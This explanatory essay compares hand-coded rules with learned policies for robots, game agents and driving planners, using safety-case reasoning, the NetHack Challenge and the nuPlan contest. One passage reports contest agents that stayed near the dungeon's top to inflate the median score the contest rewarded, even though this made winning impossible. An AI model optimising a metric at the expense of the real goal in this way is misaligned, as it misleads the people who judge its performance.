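# When hand-coded structure outperforms learned policies, and what that implies for safety cases

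## Hand-coded systems, learned policies and safety cases: the background

Engineers can write down a machine's behaviour as rules, planning procedures and maps, or they can train a program on data, in which case no engineer spells the behaviour out. Robots, aircraft systems and driverless cars rely on both approaches, often in the same machine. AI researchers have long argued about which performs better. Before a machine that can hurt people goes into service, its makers have to give reasons for trusting it, and the reasons they can give depend a good deal on how they built it.

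### Rules, policies and mixtures

A warehouse robot that carries shelves along aisles where people also walk must stop for them. Engineers might write a rule that makes the robot brake if its laser scanner detects an object less than two metres ahead. This is an example of hand-coded structure, which includes the rules, planners, maps and module boundaries that engineers write themselves. Alternatively, they might train a neural network to imitate recordings of skilled operators steering the robot, or train it in simulated shifts with a reward for deliveries and a penalty for collisions. This produces a learned policy, a function from observations to actions whose behaviour comes from training on demonstrations or rewards. The trained robot may well brake at two metres in every test, but its program contains no explicit two-metre rule, and the engineers find out where it brakes mostly by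 testing it.

An end-to-end system for this robot could be a network that takes in camera images and puts out wheel speeds, with nothing in between that engineers fixed in advance. A chain of networks also counts as end-to-end if the team trains the whole chain together. A modular system splits the work into parts, here a perception module that finds people, a planner that picks a path, and a controller that turns the wheels. Each part passes the next an explicit quantity, called the interface, which in this robot might be a list that anyone can read, with entries such as "person, 3.1 metres ahead, walking left at 1.2 metres per second".

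"Modular" and "hand-coded" are different properties, though people often confuse them. The perception module of a modern robot is usually a trained network, because nobody has managed to write rules for recognizing a person from pixels. The planner can be a trained network too. A robot made entirely of trained parts is still modular as long as those parts pass readable lists to each other, and a hand-coded program can have no separate modules at all.

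In a hybrid system, learned and hand-coded parts share the decision. A common form pairs a learned planner with a runtime check, a component that inspects each proposed action and can veto or replace it. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a version for cars in which a main channel built on machine learning proposes a manoeuvre, a checker examines it, and a selector approves it, rejects it or switches to a fallback channel that puts the car in a low-risk state. In the warehouse, the network would propose a speed, and a short rule would cut it to zero whenever somebody stood too close.

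### What a safety case contains

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the practice in 1965, and it has since spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings.

The basic parts of a safety case are claims, evidence and arguments. A claim asserts a property of something; *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) gives the example "The train is safe". Evidence consists of test logs, measurements, proofs and other items that establish facts. The argument connects those facts to the claim. There are also defeaters, which are recorded doubts about any of these three parts.

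For the robot, the claim might be that it will come to rest before touching anyone in these aisles, at speeds up to 1.5 metres per second. The evidence is that the scanner and computer react within a tenth of a second and that the brakes then stop the robot in 0.8 metres. The argument is that the robot travels 0.15 metres before braking and 0.8 metres after, a little under one metre in all, and the rule triggers at two metres. Then somebody raises a defeater, that the person may be walking towards the robot. Stopping takes nearly 1.2 seconds, in which a brisk walker covers about 1.75 metres. Together they close 2.7 metres, so they meet while the robot is still moving. The engineers raise the threshold to three metres and redo the calculation. They could find the mistake on paper because the threshold was a number in a rule.

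*Assurance 2.0* (2020), which sets out a framework for more rigorous safety cases, requires evidence to distinguish between a claim and its alternatives, including its negation. Evidence that doesn't is worthless, however much of it there is. For example, a month without collisions in an aisle nobody uses doesn't help show that a robot stops for people, because a robot that ignores people would have the same record. Safety engineers call cases that never face this sort of test "paper safety", which Feakins and colleagues describe as a bureaucratic exercise that rubber-stamps a conclusion.

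The evidence comes in two main kinds. Statistical testing means running the finished system in conditions like those it will meet and counting failures. Structural evidence comes from how engineers built the system, including the design, the analysis of each part, proofs about some parts, and the care taken during development. Established industries rely heavily on structural evidence. Feakins and colleagues say that aerospace systems are safe to deploy because of engineering decisions throughout development, and that tests such as firing birds at propellers are one step among many.

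### The rule of three

Showing by testing alone that a system rarely fails takes many trials. If a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent, its chance of getting through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *p*, a tester needs enough trials without a failure that a system failing at rate *p* would have at most a 5% chance of passing them all. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*), which is very nearly 3/*p* for small *p*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the warehouse's owner will tolerate one missed stop in 10,000 encounters with people, the robot needs about 30,000 encounters without a miss.

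That is a few weeks' work in a busy warehouse. The number is far larger for rare, catastrophic failures. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied the formula to driverless cars. Human drivers in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013, so *p* is 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile and the required run is about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. If one death occurred, the same method would require roughly 435 million miles. Showing that the cars are 20% better than people, with 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet.

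The problem is specific to rare events. For reported injuries, which are about seventy times as common as deaths, Kalra and Paddock put the required failure-free run at 3.9 million miles, which would take two months of driving. For reported crashes, they put it at 1.6 million miles.

Mileage on this scale now exists. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had logged 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It has reported large, statistically significant reductions in injury crashes, but it gives no separate result for fatal crashes because the mileage is still too small to show a significant difference. The total also pools many software releases. The rule of three assumes that neither the system nor its environment changes, and when a company improves its cars every few weeks, each update violates that assumption. Jones (2025), in *Autonomous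 Vehicle Safety*, quotes a message from Lorenzo Strigini, a specialist in software reliability, who identifies the same assumption but still accepts the RAND conclusion for anyone whose only evidence is accident-free driving.

The word "only" is where structure comes in. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, worked out how to combine road miles with what engineers already have reason to believe. The assessor starts with a prior confidence θ that the car meets some engineering target ε, a failure rate well below the rate *p* that the assessor wants to claim. This says little about how likely each possible failure rate is, and an infinite number of probability distributions would fit it. The method picks the one that gives the most pessimistic answer. For a run of *n* miles with no deaths, the pessimistic distribution has a car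 that only just meets the target if it meets it at all, and is only just worse than *p* otherwise. Confidence in the claim is then at least

θ(1 − ε)^*n* / [θ(1 − ε)^*n* + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)^*n*].

With the human fatality rate as *p* and a target a hundred times safer, an assessor who starts at even odds needs about 273 million miles to reach 95% confidence. That is almost exactly the RAND figure, though the comparison is loose because classical and Bayesian confidence mean different things. An assessor who starts at 90% needs about 69 million miles, and one who starts at 10% needs about 477 million. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) draws the same practical conclusion, that high prior confidence could reduce testing to a feasible level.

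Zhao and colleagues suggest that a starting confidence of 90% might come from safety subsystems with simple jobs, such as bringing the car to a safe stop. Engineers can possibly build these without machine learning and verify them by conventional methods. That possibility is the strongest practical reason to want hand-coded structure in a machine that also learns. But an assessor who starts at 95% needs no road miles, so the whole case rests on whatever justified the 95%. The best source the paper offers is the record of similar systems that engineers proved free of safety faults in similar ways, and how many of them turned out to have none, but that record is short for new kinds of machine.

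### Before the accident and after it

Structure can improve a system's verifiability, which is the ability to show, before use, that a property holds. Verification needs a specification, a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. "Whenever the scanner distance is under three metres, the command is brake" is a specification, and an engineer can check the stopping rule against it for every possible distance. An engineer can't do the same with "Whenever there is a person in the image, the command is brake", because no one has a definition of a person in pixels. Researchers can prove some properties of trained networks, but only properties they can state precisely.

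Auditability is the ability to find out afterwards which decision failed. Suppose a modular robot has hit someone. Investigators can check the log for the list that perception passed to the planner. If the person is missing from the list, perception failed. If the list has the person at 1.5 metres and the planner chose to carry on, the planner failed. Perception and planning are each a decision point, a place where the system makes a named choice on recorded inputs that people can inspect later. An end-to-end robot leaves a record of images and wheel speeds. Investigators can usefully replay the images, alter them and see what changes, but they have no intermediate list to check.

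Salako and Muhammad describe such an audit of the checker in a driverless car. Engineers log each decision to allow or intervene, together with the software version, inputs and driving conditions, and analysts later judge what the right decision would have been. In their invented sample log, the checker wrongly allows a manoeuvre when the car is travelling at 14.5 metres per second, 20.9 metres from an object and closing on it at 7.3 metres per second. Two entries earlier, it intervenes unnecessarily. These two types of error have different consequences, and the paper's main result is that a log which records failures without their type can lead to dangerously optimistic claims about reliability, even when the assessor tries to be conservative.

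After the checker brakes, nobody can observe what would have happened if it had not, so a safe outcome does not prove that braking was necessary. Analysts have to simulate the alternative, and the result depends on their model.

Being verifiable doesn't guarantee that a system is auditable, or the reverse. A robot with learned perception and a learned planner may be impossible to verify but still easy to audit, because auditors can read the list that perception passes to the planner. A robot with a proven stopping rule is hard to audit if it keeps no logs.

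### The Bitter Lesson and a reply

In the well-known essay *The Bitter Lesson*, however, Rich Sutton (2019) concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit computation eventually outperform methods that build in human knowledge by a large margin. The program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of the game. Search also prevailed in Go twenty years later, combined with learning from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical models beat systems built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract as early as the 1970s, and in computer vision, trained networks replaced hand-designed features.

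Sutton argues that researchers keep making the mistake because the available computing power looks fixed over the length of one project. Building in knowledge is then the obvious way to improve a system, and it does help. Over a slightly longer period, computation gets far cheaper, but the knowledge-based system plateaus, and its complications make the new computing power harder to use.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within about a week in *A Better Lesson*. His main objection is that learned systems still depend on human ingenuity, but in different places. Image-recognition networks of the time worked because people had designed them to recognize an object wherever it appeared in the frame. People chose the architecture, the training regime and the labels. As an example of what goes wrong without built-in knowledge, Brooks cited an autonomous-driving network that mistook a stop sign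 with some tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. No human makes this error, because stop signs are red and speed limit signs are white. He wanted researchers to count everything a solution requires, including data, electricity and human design work.

His warning that costs would make the approach impractical looks weak now, given how far training has scaled since 2019. His point about displaced ingenuity has held up better, and it matters for safety because knowledge that engineers put into a training set is harder to inspect than knowledge they put into a rule.

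Sutton's lesson also does not exactly match the contrast between hand-coded and learned systems. Search is one of the two methods he says work best, and a planner that generates and scores thousands of candidate paths is hand-coded structure that improves with faster processors. *The Bitter Lesson* is about which methods perform best, not which are safe, and the makers of the best-performing system may have little evidence for a safety case beyond the miles it has driven.

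### What "only postpones the problem" could mean

Some people apply the Bitter Lesson to safety and complain that hand-coded structure only postpones the problem. They may mean any of four things, and each calls for different evidence.

In the most direct sense, which is Sutton's own, the hand-coded system's lead shrinks over time. For example, a rule-based robot might beat a learned one this year, then lose to it once the learned one has been trained on ten times the data. Repeated contests on the same task can establish whether this happens.

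The difficulty may instead have moved into perception. The stopping rule is provably correct, but only for people on the list that the network compiles. If the network misses someone crouching behind a pallet, the robot hits them even though the proof remains valid. Evidence of this problem would be accidents in which the rule worked exactly as written on a wrong description of the world.

A third possibility is that the rules become too numerous to maintain. Suppose a robot should stop for people, but plastic strips hanging in a doorway also trigger its scanner. The engineers add an exception for the strips, then need another rule for when someone walks through them. Twenty yes-or-no conditions of this kind make more than a million combinations, too many for any team to review. Sutton thinks this is unavoidable because the outside world is endlessly complex.

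Finally, the check may itself have to be learned. A rule about distance is easy to write, but a rule against "driving in a way that would startle a worker on a ladder" is hard, so engineers who want one will probably train a network instead. That network has its own error rate, which someone has to estimate by testing, with the same arithmetic as before. How serious this problem is depends on how many of the important dangers simple rules can catch.

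It makes sense to ask the same four questions about every machine in which engineers have compared or combined hand-coded structure with learned policies, because the answers differ among warehouse robots, game-playing programs, drones and cars. The questions are whether the structure outperformed the learned policy, whether its lead lasted, what it allowed people to verify or audit, and what went wrong in spite of it.

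## The 2021 NetHack Challenge: rule-based bots against trained agents

NetHack is a computer game, first released in 1987, in which the player explores a dungeon drawn in text characters. To win, the player has to descend through about 50 levels, take an object called the Amulet of Yendor and carry it back out, which players call ascending. In 2021, AI researchers invited programmers to build agents for the game by any method, then ranked rule-based bots and trained networks under the same conditions. The rule-based bots won by a wide margin. Researchers have since studied the winner's code closely, so there is good evidence about why it did well and how its structure helped.

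### The game and the contest

NetHack generates a new dungeon for every game, so a program can't memorise a route. The game has hundreds of types of monsters and objects, and winning can take hundreds of thousands of steps. Death is permanent, so a player who dies has to start again from the beginning. Players also need to know a lot that the screen doesn't show. For example, hitting a monster called the floating eye can paralyse the player for long enough that something else kills them. Players often rely on wikis and spoiler lists for these facts.

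The contest was held at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and drew 483 entrants. Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues (2022), who include the organisers and several competitors, describe it in *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge*. One track was for agents that made substantial use of a neural network, and another was for agents that used none. The organisers also offered prizes for the best agent overall and the best from an academic or independent team. In the final round, each submission played 4,096 games. The organisers rotated the starting character, so teams couldn't specialise in a strong fighter such as the Valkyrie and also had to play the weak Tourist.

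The organisers ranked agents by number of games won, then by median score, then by mean score. Players earn points for actions such as killing monsters and going deeper into the dungeon. A higher score usually indicates better play, but it doesn't measure progress towards winning. A player can win with as few as 12,200 points, while the average for winning human games is 6.98 million.

### How AutoAscend works

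The winning bot, AutoAscend, starts by updating its own record of the game, because the screen shows only the current dungeon level. It parses the on-screen messages and pop-up menus and tracks its inventory, nearby monsters and every level it has visited, including traps, shops and the age of any corpses.

Next, the bot picks a strategy, a hand-written routine for a goal such as exploring a level or fighting. The eleven main strategies share a set of smaller routines. A controller chooses a strategy by checking conditions the programmers attached to each one. A strategy usually runs for many moves, but a more urgent one can interrupt it. If a monster appears during exploration, the combat strategy takes over, and emergency healing can interrupt combat.

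The combat strategy considers 34 possible actions. The bot can move, strike, shoot or zap a wand in any of eight directions, which makes 32, and it can also wait or write "Elbereth", a word that wards off some monsters. A hand-written formula scores each action, and the bot takes the one with the highest score. The programmers based the formula's damage estimates on NetHack's source code and the players' wiki.

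Finally, the bot turns its choice into keypresses. Throwing a dagger takes three: one to start the throw, one to choose the item and one to set the direction. The programmers wrapped sequences like this in single commands, so the strategies don't have to specify individual keys.

Some of AutoAscend's most useful rules are very simple. The bot eats fresh, safe corpses until it is full. If there are none, it eats stored rations once it is hungry. If it is fainting from hunger, it prays, unless it has prayed in the last 500 turns. The team found that these rules helped significantly, especially for weak fighters. The overall plan is also simple. According to *Playing NetHack with LLMs* (2024), the bot stays on the first dungeon level until its character reaches experience level 8, then descends quickly.

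### Who won, and by how much

No agent won a game in more than half a million evaluation runs, so the median score decided the ranking. Rule-based bots took the top three places overall. AutoAscend's median was about 5,300, nearly three times that of the best entry in the neural track. The highest score by a rule-based bot in any single game was about five times the highest by a neural agent.

The winner of the neural track, RAPH, was a hybrid. When a monster came within a set distance, a trained network chose how to fight. The rest of the time, RAPH went down a list of hand-coded skills and used the first one that applied. Fighting accounts for most of the score, but AutoAscend still did far better with a hand-written formula for it. This doesn't prove that the formula fights better than the network, because the two programs differed in almost everything else. AutoAscend's team thought that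 a model trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) could improve on their formula.

Kakao Brain, the runner-up in the neural track, trained its networks from scratch by reinforcement learning. Its engineers still divided the keyboard into separate menus for actions, directions and items, and designed special rewards for five of the weaker characters.

The competition's website, NetHack Challenge (2021), reports that both winning rule-based teams had meant to enter the neural track but switched because their hand-written methods scaled much better. These teams often had extensive machine-learning experience, so the result is hard to explain as game experts beating researchers who didn't know the game. They also wrote their bots from scratch, often in many thousands of lines of code, whereas the organisers gave neural teams working baselines to build on. The result fits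 Sutton's observation in the Bitter Lesson that building in knowledge helps within the span of a single project.

Hambro and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to memory and planning. A programmer can write a routine called "Find Minetown" and decide when to run it, but a network that learns from rewards has to discover such a plan itself, with very little feedback. Programmers could also copy facts from the wiki into their code, and nobody had a good way to give those facts to a network.

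Still, AutoAscend didn't play well by human standards. The NetHack wiki counts scores below 2,000 as beginner level, and the organisers considered 5,300 only just above it. The bot did much better with strong characters, and about one in twenty of its Valkyries scored over 30,000.

### Training networks to copy the bot

Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus (2023), in *NetHack is Hard to Hack*, tried to find out what the neural agents were missing. They added about a dozen lines to AutoAscend so that it recorded which strategy produced each keypress, then ran it for nearly 110,000 games. The resulting dataset, HiHack, contains over three billion steps. They trained networks on it to predict the bot's next keypress, a method called behavioural cloning.

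Some of these networks also learned from the strategy labels. One part of the network predicted which strategy AutoAscend would use, and that prediction selected a smaller, strategy-specific network to choose which key to press. The researchers tried this with an LSTM, an older type of network that carries a memory from step to step, and with a larger model that combined an LSTM with a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. They also tested networks that kept imitating the bot while learning from their own games by reinforcement learning. The median scores were as follows.

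| Agent | Imitation only | Imitation and reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 403 | 779 |
| LSTM with strategy labels | 614 | 972 |
| Transformer-LSTM | 914 | 887 |
| Transformer-LSTM with strategy labels | 731 | 894 |
| AutoAscend, for comparison | 4,918 | |

The labels raised the LSTM's median by about 50%. Enlarging the same part of the network without labels brought no improvement, so the gain didn't come simply from having more parameters. With imitation alone, however, the labels made the transformer worse. Piterbarg and colleagues think this is because the larger model was already overfitting, or learning details of the training games that didn't carry over to new ones. The best network was the small LSTM with both labels and reinforcement learning, and its median was a fifth of AutoAscend's.

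More data and larger models didn't close the gap either. As the training set grew from 10 games to 100,000, the gains shrank and the mean score levelled off at around 1,000, compared with about 8,500 for the bot. Doubling the transformer to 98.9 million parameters lowered its score.

The paper concludes that scale alone is not enough, but its experiments were small. Each network trained for 48 hours on a single graphics processor, so the results are weak evidence about what a thousand times more computing power would do. The networks also had a harder job than AutoAscend, the bot they were copying. HiHack records the screen, the keypress and the name of the strategy, but not AutoAscend's notes on other levels or old corpses, so a network had to infer that information from what it had seen earlier. That may explain part of the gap.

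### What the strategy log could and couldn't show

AutoAscend was easy to audit. Its team built a debugging display that showed the map, the inventory and the stack of active strategies before every keypress. If a character died, a programmer could see which strategy was running and what the bot had recorded about its surroundings. If the character died while praying, the programmer could look up the 500-turn rule and change the number. The same kind of log for RAPH would show whether the network or a rule selected the action, but not why the network's output was to stand and fight.

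Logs of this kind help people find faults in individual rules, but one of the contest's clearest faults was in what the teams were trying to achieve. Hambro and colleagues found that several agents stayed near the top of the dungeon as a strategy. This protected weak characters and raised the median score, which the contest rewarded, but it made winning impossible. It probably also contributed to the large number of characters that starved, because food runs out if an agent doesn't explore.

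A programmer could also verify a few narrow properties of AutoAscend, for instance that the combat code never chooses to attack a monster listed as a floating eye. Rules like this are easy to check partly because NetHack provides the program with a list of what is on each visible square, except in special cases such as when the character is hallucinating. The warehouse robot depends on its perception network for that information. The contest therefore compared decision-making with most of the perception problem already solved, which suits hand-written rules.

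Nobody had a specification for staying alive, the property that matters most, and the contest didn't measure it. A median score gives almost no information about the worst games. AutoAscend's would have been the same if the lowest-scoring 40% of its games had all ended on the first turn. A safety case would need evidence of how often the bot dies and under what conditions. The evidence on winning is clear. AutoAscend won none of its 4,096 games, even though its programmers could explain its decisions in detail. By the rule of three, this means with 95% confidence that its chance of winning was below about 0.07%.

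### Language models catch up

Large language models initially played NetHack very poorly. The game benchmark BALROG measures an agent's progress by its dungeon depth and experience level, then converts this into the share of human games that were won after reaching that point. In the early results on BALROG's *NetHack Learning Environment* page, the best model, OpenAI's o1-preview, averaged 1.57%.

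Hand-written structure helps language models too. In *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues (2026) wrote a library of 78 skills, such as exploring a level or picking up armour, and let 14 language models choose among them instead of pressing individual keys. Average progress rose from 0.69% to 1.98%, and the cost per game fell by 86%. Two small models also learned much faster by reinforcement learning when they had the skills. After further training on a larger model's games, the better of the two reached dungeon level 5.9 on average, with a mean score of about 1,000. In the tests by Piterbarg and colleagues, AutoAscend reached only level 3.1 but scored over 8,500. The test settings differed, but the ranking can depend heavily on whether agents are compared by depth or by score.

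In one of these experiments, GPT-5's character was trapped in a vault, where a guard demands that intruders give up their gold, and the library had no skill for dropping it. After several useless attempts with other skills, GPT-5 dropped the gold using basic commands, walked out along the exit corridor and went back to using the skills. AutoAscend can also escape a vault this way, but only because its programmers anticipated vaults and wrote a rule for them. No team can anticipate every such situation, so the ability to improvise is an advantage over a fixed set of rules.

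Stronger models have since gone much further. In *PRO-LONG*, Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models a complete log of their play and let them search it with code. The best single game scored 25.7% on BALROG's scale, compared with 20.6% for the best published run, by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. When an agent could play the same dungeon five times and keep its log, its best result was 40.8%.

On September 21, 2026, GPT-6 Astra won the game. Kenny believes this was the first recorded win by a language-model agent (*An LLM Beat NetHack*, 2026). Astra played a dwarven Valkyrie and won on its third attempt, after 37,140 turns. In January, Kenny had been convinced that success would depend on carefully hand-crafting a harness, the software that connects a model to the game. Astra instead wrote its own, including helper routines for the tedious parts and files for memory.

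The rule-based bots' lead in the 2021 contest didn't last, at least on the contest's main criterion of winning. It's less clear how a language model would do on the median score, because winning one of three games with a strong character is very different from playing 4,096 games with rotating characters. Ryan, Khan and Wilson (2026) point out in *Beating the frontier on NetHack* that AI agents and hard-coded bots have both relied on lucky dungeons and beginner-friendly characters for their wins. Two bots had beaten an earlier version of the game before 2021, one of them by predicting its random numbers, a trick the developers soon blocked.

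Ryan, Khan and Wilson work at Antithesis, a software-testing company whose system can find a winning sequence of moves in nearly 80% of dungeons within five minutes. The system searches through many possible continuations of the same game, so a death rules out only one line of play. The result is a big achievement for search, but it isn't evidence that an agent with only one life would survive.

Astra won using structure that no engineer had designed. Its harness contained explicit code and stored notes, much as AutoAscend did, but Kenny neither wrote nor read the code. People could still audit such code, but somebody would have to study it before it could support a safety case, and an agent that writes new code for each task would need a new review each time.

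## The 2023 nuPlan driving contest: a simple rule-based planner wins, and is later overtaken

nuPlan is a collection of recorded city driving, together with a simulator, that the driverless-car company Motional released for testing planners, which choose a car's path and speed. In the 2023 contest on nuPlan, the winning car drove by rules, mainly a car-following formula from 2000 run with fifteen different settings. Networks that had learned by copying human drivers scored far lower in the same simulator. Networks trained by trial and error overtook the rules in 2025, and by September 2026 they were well ahead on difficult scenes.

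### The benchmark and its three scores

In *nuPlan*, Caesar, Kabzan and colleagues (2021) proposed the benchmark because they considered the existing test of long-term planning unfair. Researchers were judging planners by the distance between a predicted path and the path a human driver took. In *Towards learning-based planning*, Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024) describe the finished version, which includes about 1,300 hours of driving recorded in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. By then, trained networks had replaced handcrafted methods for recognizing objects and predicting their movements, but planning had been slower to change.

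The simulator turns the recordings into 15-second scenarios. A planner receives a map, a route, and the positions and speeds of everything nearby over the past two seconds, and must return a path for the next eight seconds. Each planner gets three scores between 0 and 100.

For the open-loop score, the simulated car follows the human driver's recorded path regardless of the planner's output, and the simulator measures how far the planner's path lies from the human's. The planner drives the car in the two closed-loop tests. In the non-reactive test, other road users replay their recorded movements, even if the car is no longer where the human driver was. In the reactive test, other vehicles respond to the car using a simple driving formula.

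The closed-loop score starts from a weighted average of four measures: keeping a safe time to collision (weight 5), progress compared with the human driver (5), obeying the speed limit (4), and comfort (2). Causing a collision, leaving the drivable area, driving into oncoming traffic, or covering less than a fifth of the human's distance can then cut the score, in most cases to zero. Suppose a car does none of these, covers 90% of the human's distance, and drives smoothly within the speed limit, but once comes within half a second of a collision. It scores (0 + 4.5 + 4 + 2)/16, or about 66 out of 100.

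### The Intelligent Driver Model

The formula that moves the other vehicles in the reactive test is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). Contestants could also use it to drive their own car. It sets the car's acceleration from its speed and the gap to the vehicle ahead:

dv/dt = a [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (g/s)²], where g = s₀ + vT + vΔv / (2√(ab)).

The car's speed is v, its target speed on an empty road is v₀, and the actual gap is s. The desired gap g is the sum of a minimum distance s₀, the distance the car covers in a time T, and a margin that grows with Δv, the speed at which the car is closing on the vehicle ahead. The maximum acceleration is a, the braking rate b affects how early the car slows down, and the exponent δ controls how quickly acceleration falls as the car nears v₀.

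Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues set s₀ to 1 metre, T to 1.5 seconds, a to 1 m/s², b to 3 m/s² and δ to 4, with v₀ equal to the speed limit (*Supplementary Material for Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, 2023). On a road with a limit of 15 m/s, a car doing 10 m/s that is 20 metres behind a van doing 8 m/s has a desired gap of 1 + 15 + 5.8 = 21.8 metres, slightly more than the actual gap. Its acceleration is 1 − 0.20 − 1.19 = −0.38 m/s² (after rounding), so it slows gently. With a gap of 40 metres it would speed up at 0.5 m/s², and with 10 metres it would brake hard, at 3.9 m/s². If the van keeps its speed, the car eventually settles about 13.6 metres behind it.

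IDM controls only speed. The car steers by following the centreline of its lane, and it treats a junction with a red light as a stationary obstacle.

### How PDM-Closed works

A single target speed made IDM too aggressive in some scenarios and too slow in others. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues therefore built PDM-Closed, a planner that tries several versions of IDM and picks the best (*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, 2023).

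The planner first searches the map for a sequence of lanes along the route and extracts their centreline. It then forecasts where other road users will be over the next eight seconds by assuming each keeps its current speed and direction.

Next it generates 15 proposals by combining five target speeds, from 20% to 100% of the speed limit, with three lines to follow: the centreline, one metre to its left, and one metre to its right. The planner simulates four seconds of each proposal, using a fast copy of nuPlan's steering controller and vehicle model, to predict where the car would actually end up.

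Finally, PDM-Closed scores each simulated drive on criteria such as collisions, progress and comfort, and selects the highest-scoring one. If even that drive would cause a collision within two seconds, the planner triggers emergency braking instead.

Removing the forecasts lowered the reactive score the most, from 92 to 86. Removing the choice of speeds lowered it to 88, and removing the sideways offsets to 89.

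### The results in 2023

Dauner and colleagues tested planners on Val14, a set of 1,118 scenarios they selected from nuPlan. The first four planners in this table are networks trained to imitate human drivers.

| Planner | Closed-loop, reactive | Closed-loop, non-reactive | Open-loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban Driver | 50 | 53 | 82 |
| GC-PGP | 55 | 59 | 83 |
| PlanCNN | 72 | 73 | 64 |
| PDM-Open | 54 | 50 | 86 |
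| IDM | 77 | 76 | 38 |
| PDM-Closed | 92 | 93 | 42 |
| PDM-Hybrid | 92 | 93 | 84 |
| Recorded human drive | 80 | 94 | 100 |

Plain IDM drove better than every imitation network, and PDM-Closed scored about 20 points higher than the best network. But the contest ranked its 25 teams by the average of all three scores, and PDM-Closed had a very poor open-loop score. Its average in the table is about 76, while the second- and third-placed teams had 87 and 85, so it would probably have lost on its own.

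The team solved this with a hybrid, adding a network that adjusts only the part of the planned path more than two seconds ahead. nuPlan's controller doesn't use that part, so the adjustment doubled the open-loop score without changing how the car drove. An early version of this hybrid won the contest with a score of 90, which it could not have done without the network. When Dauner and colleagues let the network adjust the whole path, the reactive score dropped from 92 to 58.

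### Why imitation scored well open-loop and badly closed-loop

In the open-loop test, every prediction starts from where a human driver was, and a network trained on thousands of similar moments can usually predict what the human did next. In the closed-loop test, each decision starts from wherever the network's last decision left the car. A small steering error puts the car slightly off the human's line, in a position that is rare in the training data, so the next error tends to be larger. The planner thus causes its own distribution shift. In one of Dauner and colleagues' examples, PDM-Open starts extrapolating its own errors after half a second and eventually leaves the road.

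*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) shows the same weakness in a newer network. The researchers trained one copy by imitation and another by letting it drive in simulation, then started both near the edge of a road. The imitation-trained copy drifted off the road, while the other slowed and steered back. Human recordings contain few recoveries like this because competent drivers rarely need them.

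An open-loop score can rise as driving gets worse. Cutting IDM's maximum acceleration to a tenth raised its open-loop score from 38 to 48 but lowered its reactive score from 77 to 54. Giving a stripped-down PDM-Open the car's recent motion raised its open-loop score from 69 to 72 but lowered its reactive score from 51 to 38. A network with that information can predict well by continuing the current motion, but it drives badly if it does so. The open-loop test also penalizes harmless differences, such as choosing a different lane from the human driver.

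### How much the win owed to the benchmark

nuPlan gives PDM-Closed a detailed map and the position of each object without simulating sensor errors, much as NetHack gives a bot a list of what is on the screen. The learned planners in the table also had inputs without sensor errors, so the comparison was fair, but it didn't test whether the rules would cope with a pedestrian the sensors missed or an outdated map.

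PDM-Closed also chooses among 15 candidate plans using a score that closely resembles the benchmark's metric. The score uses the same weights and leaves out only two terms. This probably explains a good part of the planner's lead over the imitation networks. *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) lists a later imitation planner, FlowDrive, at 85.4 on the reactive test by itself and 93.0 with PDM scoring and extra guidance. Scoring can't explain the whole lead, because plain IDM does no scoring and still beat the networks of 2023.

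The simulated traffic was also easy to handle. *When Planners Meet Reality* (2025) notes that nuPlan's reactive vehicles follow IDM by default, so PDM-Closed drove among cars that used the same formula it did. Dauner and colleagues describe this traffic as unrealistically passive. They also acknowledge that PDM-Closed can't change lanes.

That limitation matters in unusual situations. *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (2024) introduced interPlan, which consists of 80 modified nuPlan scenarios, ten for each of eight types. The types include construction zones, accidents, jaywalking pedestrians, overtaking through the oncoming lane, and lane changes in light, medium and heavy traffic. The researchers tested planners on these scenarios without further training. PDM-Closed scored 42, less than half its usual result, and IDM scored 31. The purely learned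 planners scored even lower, from 4 for Urban Driver to 25 for PDM-Open. The highest score in the original comparison was 53, for a hybrid in which a language model adjusted PDM-Closed.

The rules generalized badly, but better than imitation did, and engineers could improve them. SPDM, a variant of PDM-Closed, scored 42 on interPlan with 15 proposals and 63.7 with 60. The increase to 60 proposals lowered its Val14 score from 92.3 to 91.6, a small loss compared with the gain of about 22 points on interPlan's rare scenes. Wu and colleagues cite that loss to argue that no single setting of SPDM is strong on both tests. *RAD-LAD* (2026) describes a new rule-based planner that can change lanes and relax its rules when stuck. It nearly doubled the best earlier rule-based score on interPlan, and combining it with a planner that reasons in language brought the score to 74.

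### Learned planners take the lead

The first improvements on PDM-Closed kept its rules. *Planning with Adaptive World Models for Autonomous Driving* (2024) combined a rule-based planner with learned predictions of how nearby traffic would behave and gained about 2% on a set of hard reactive scenarios.

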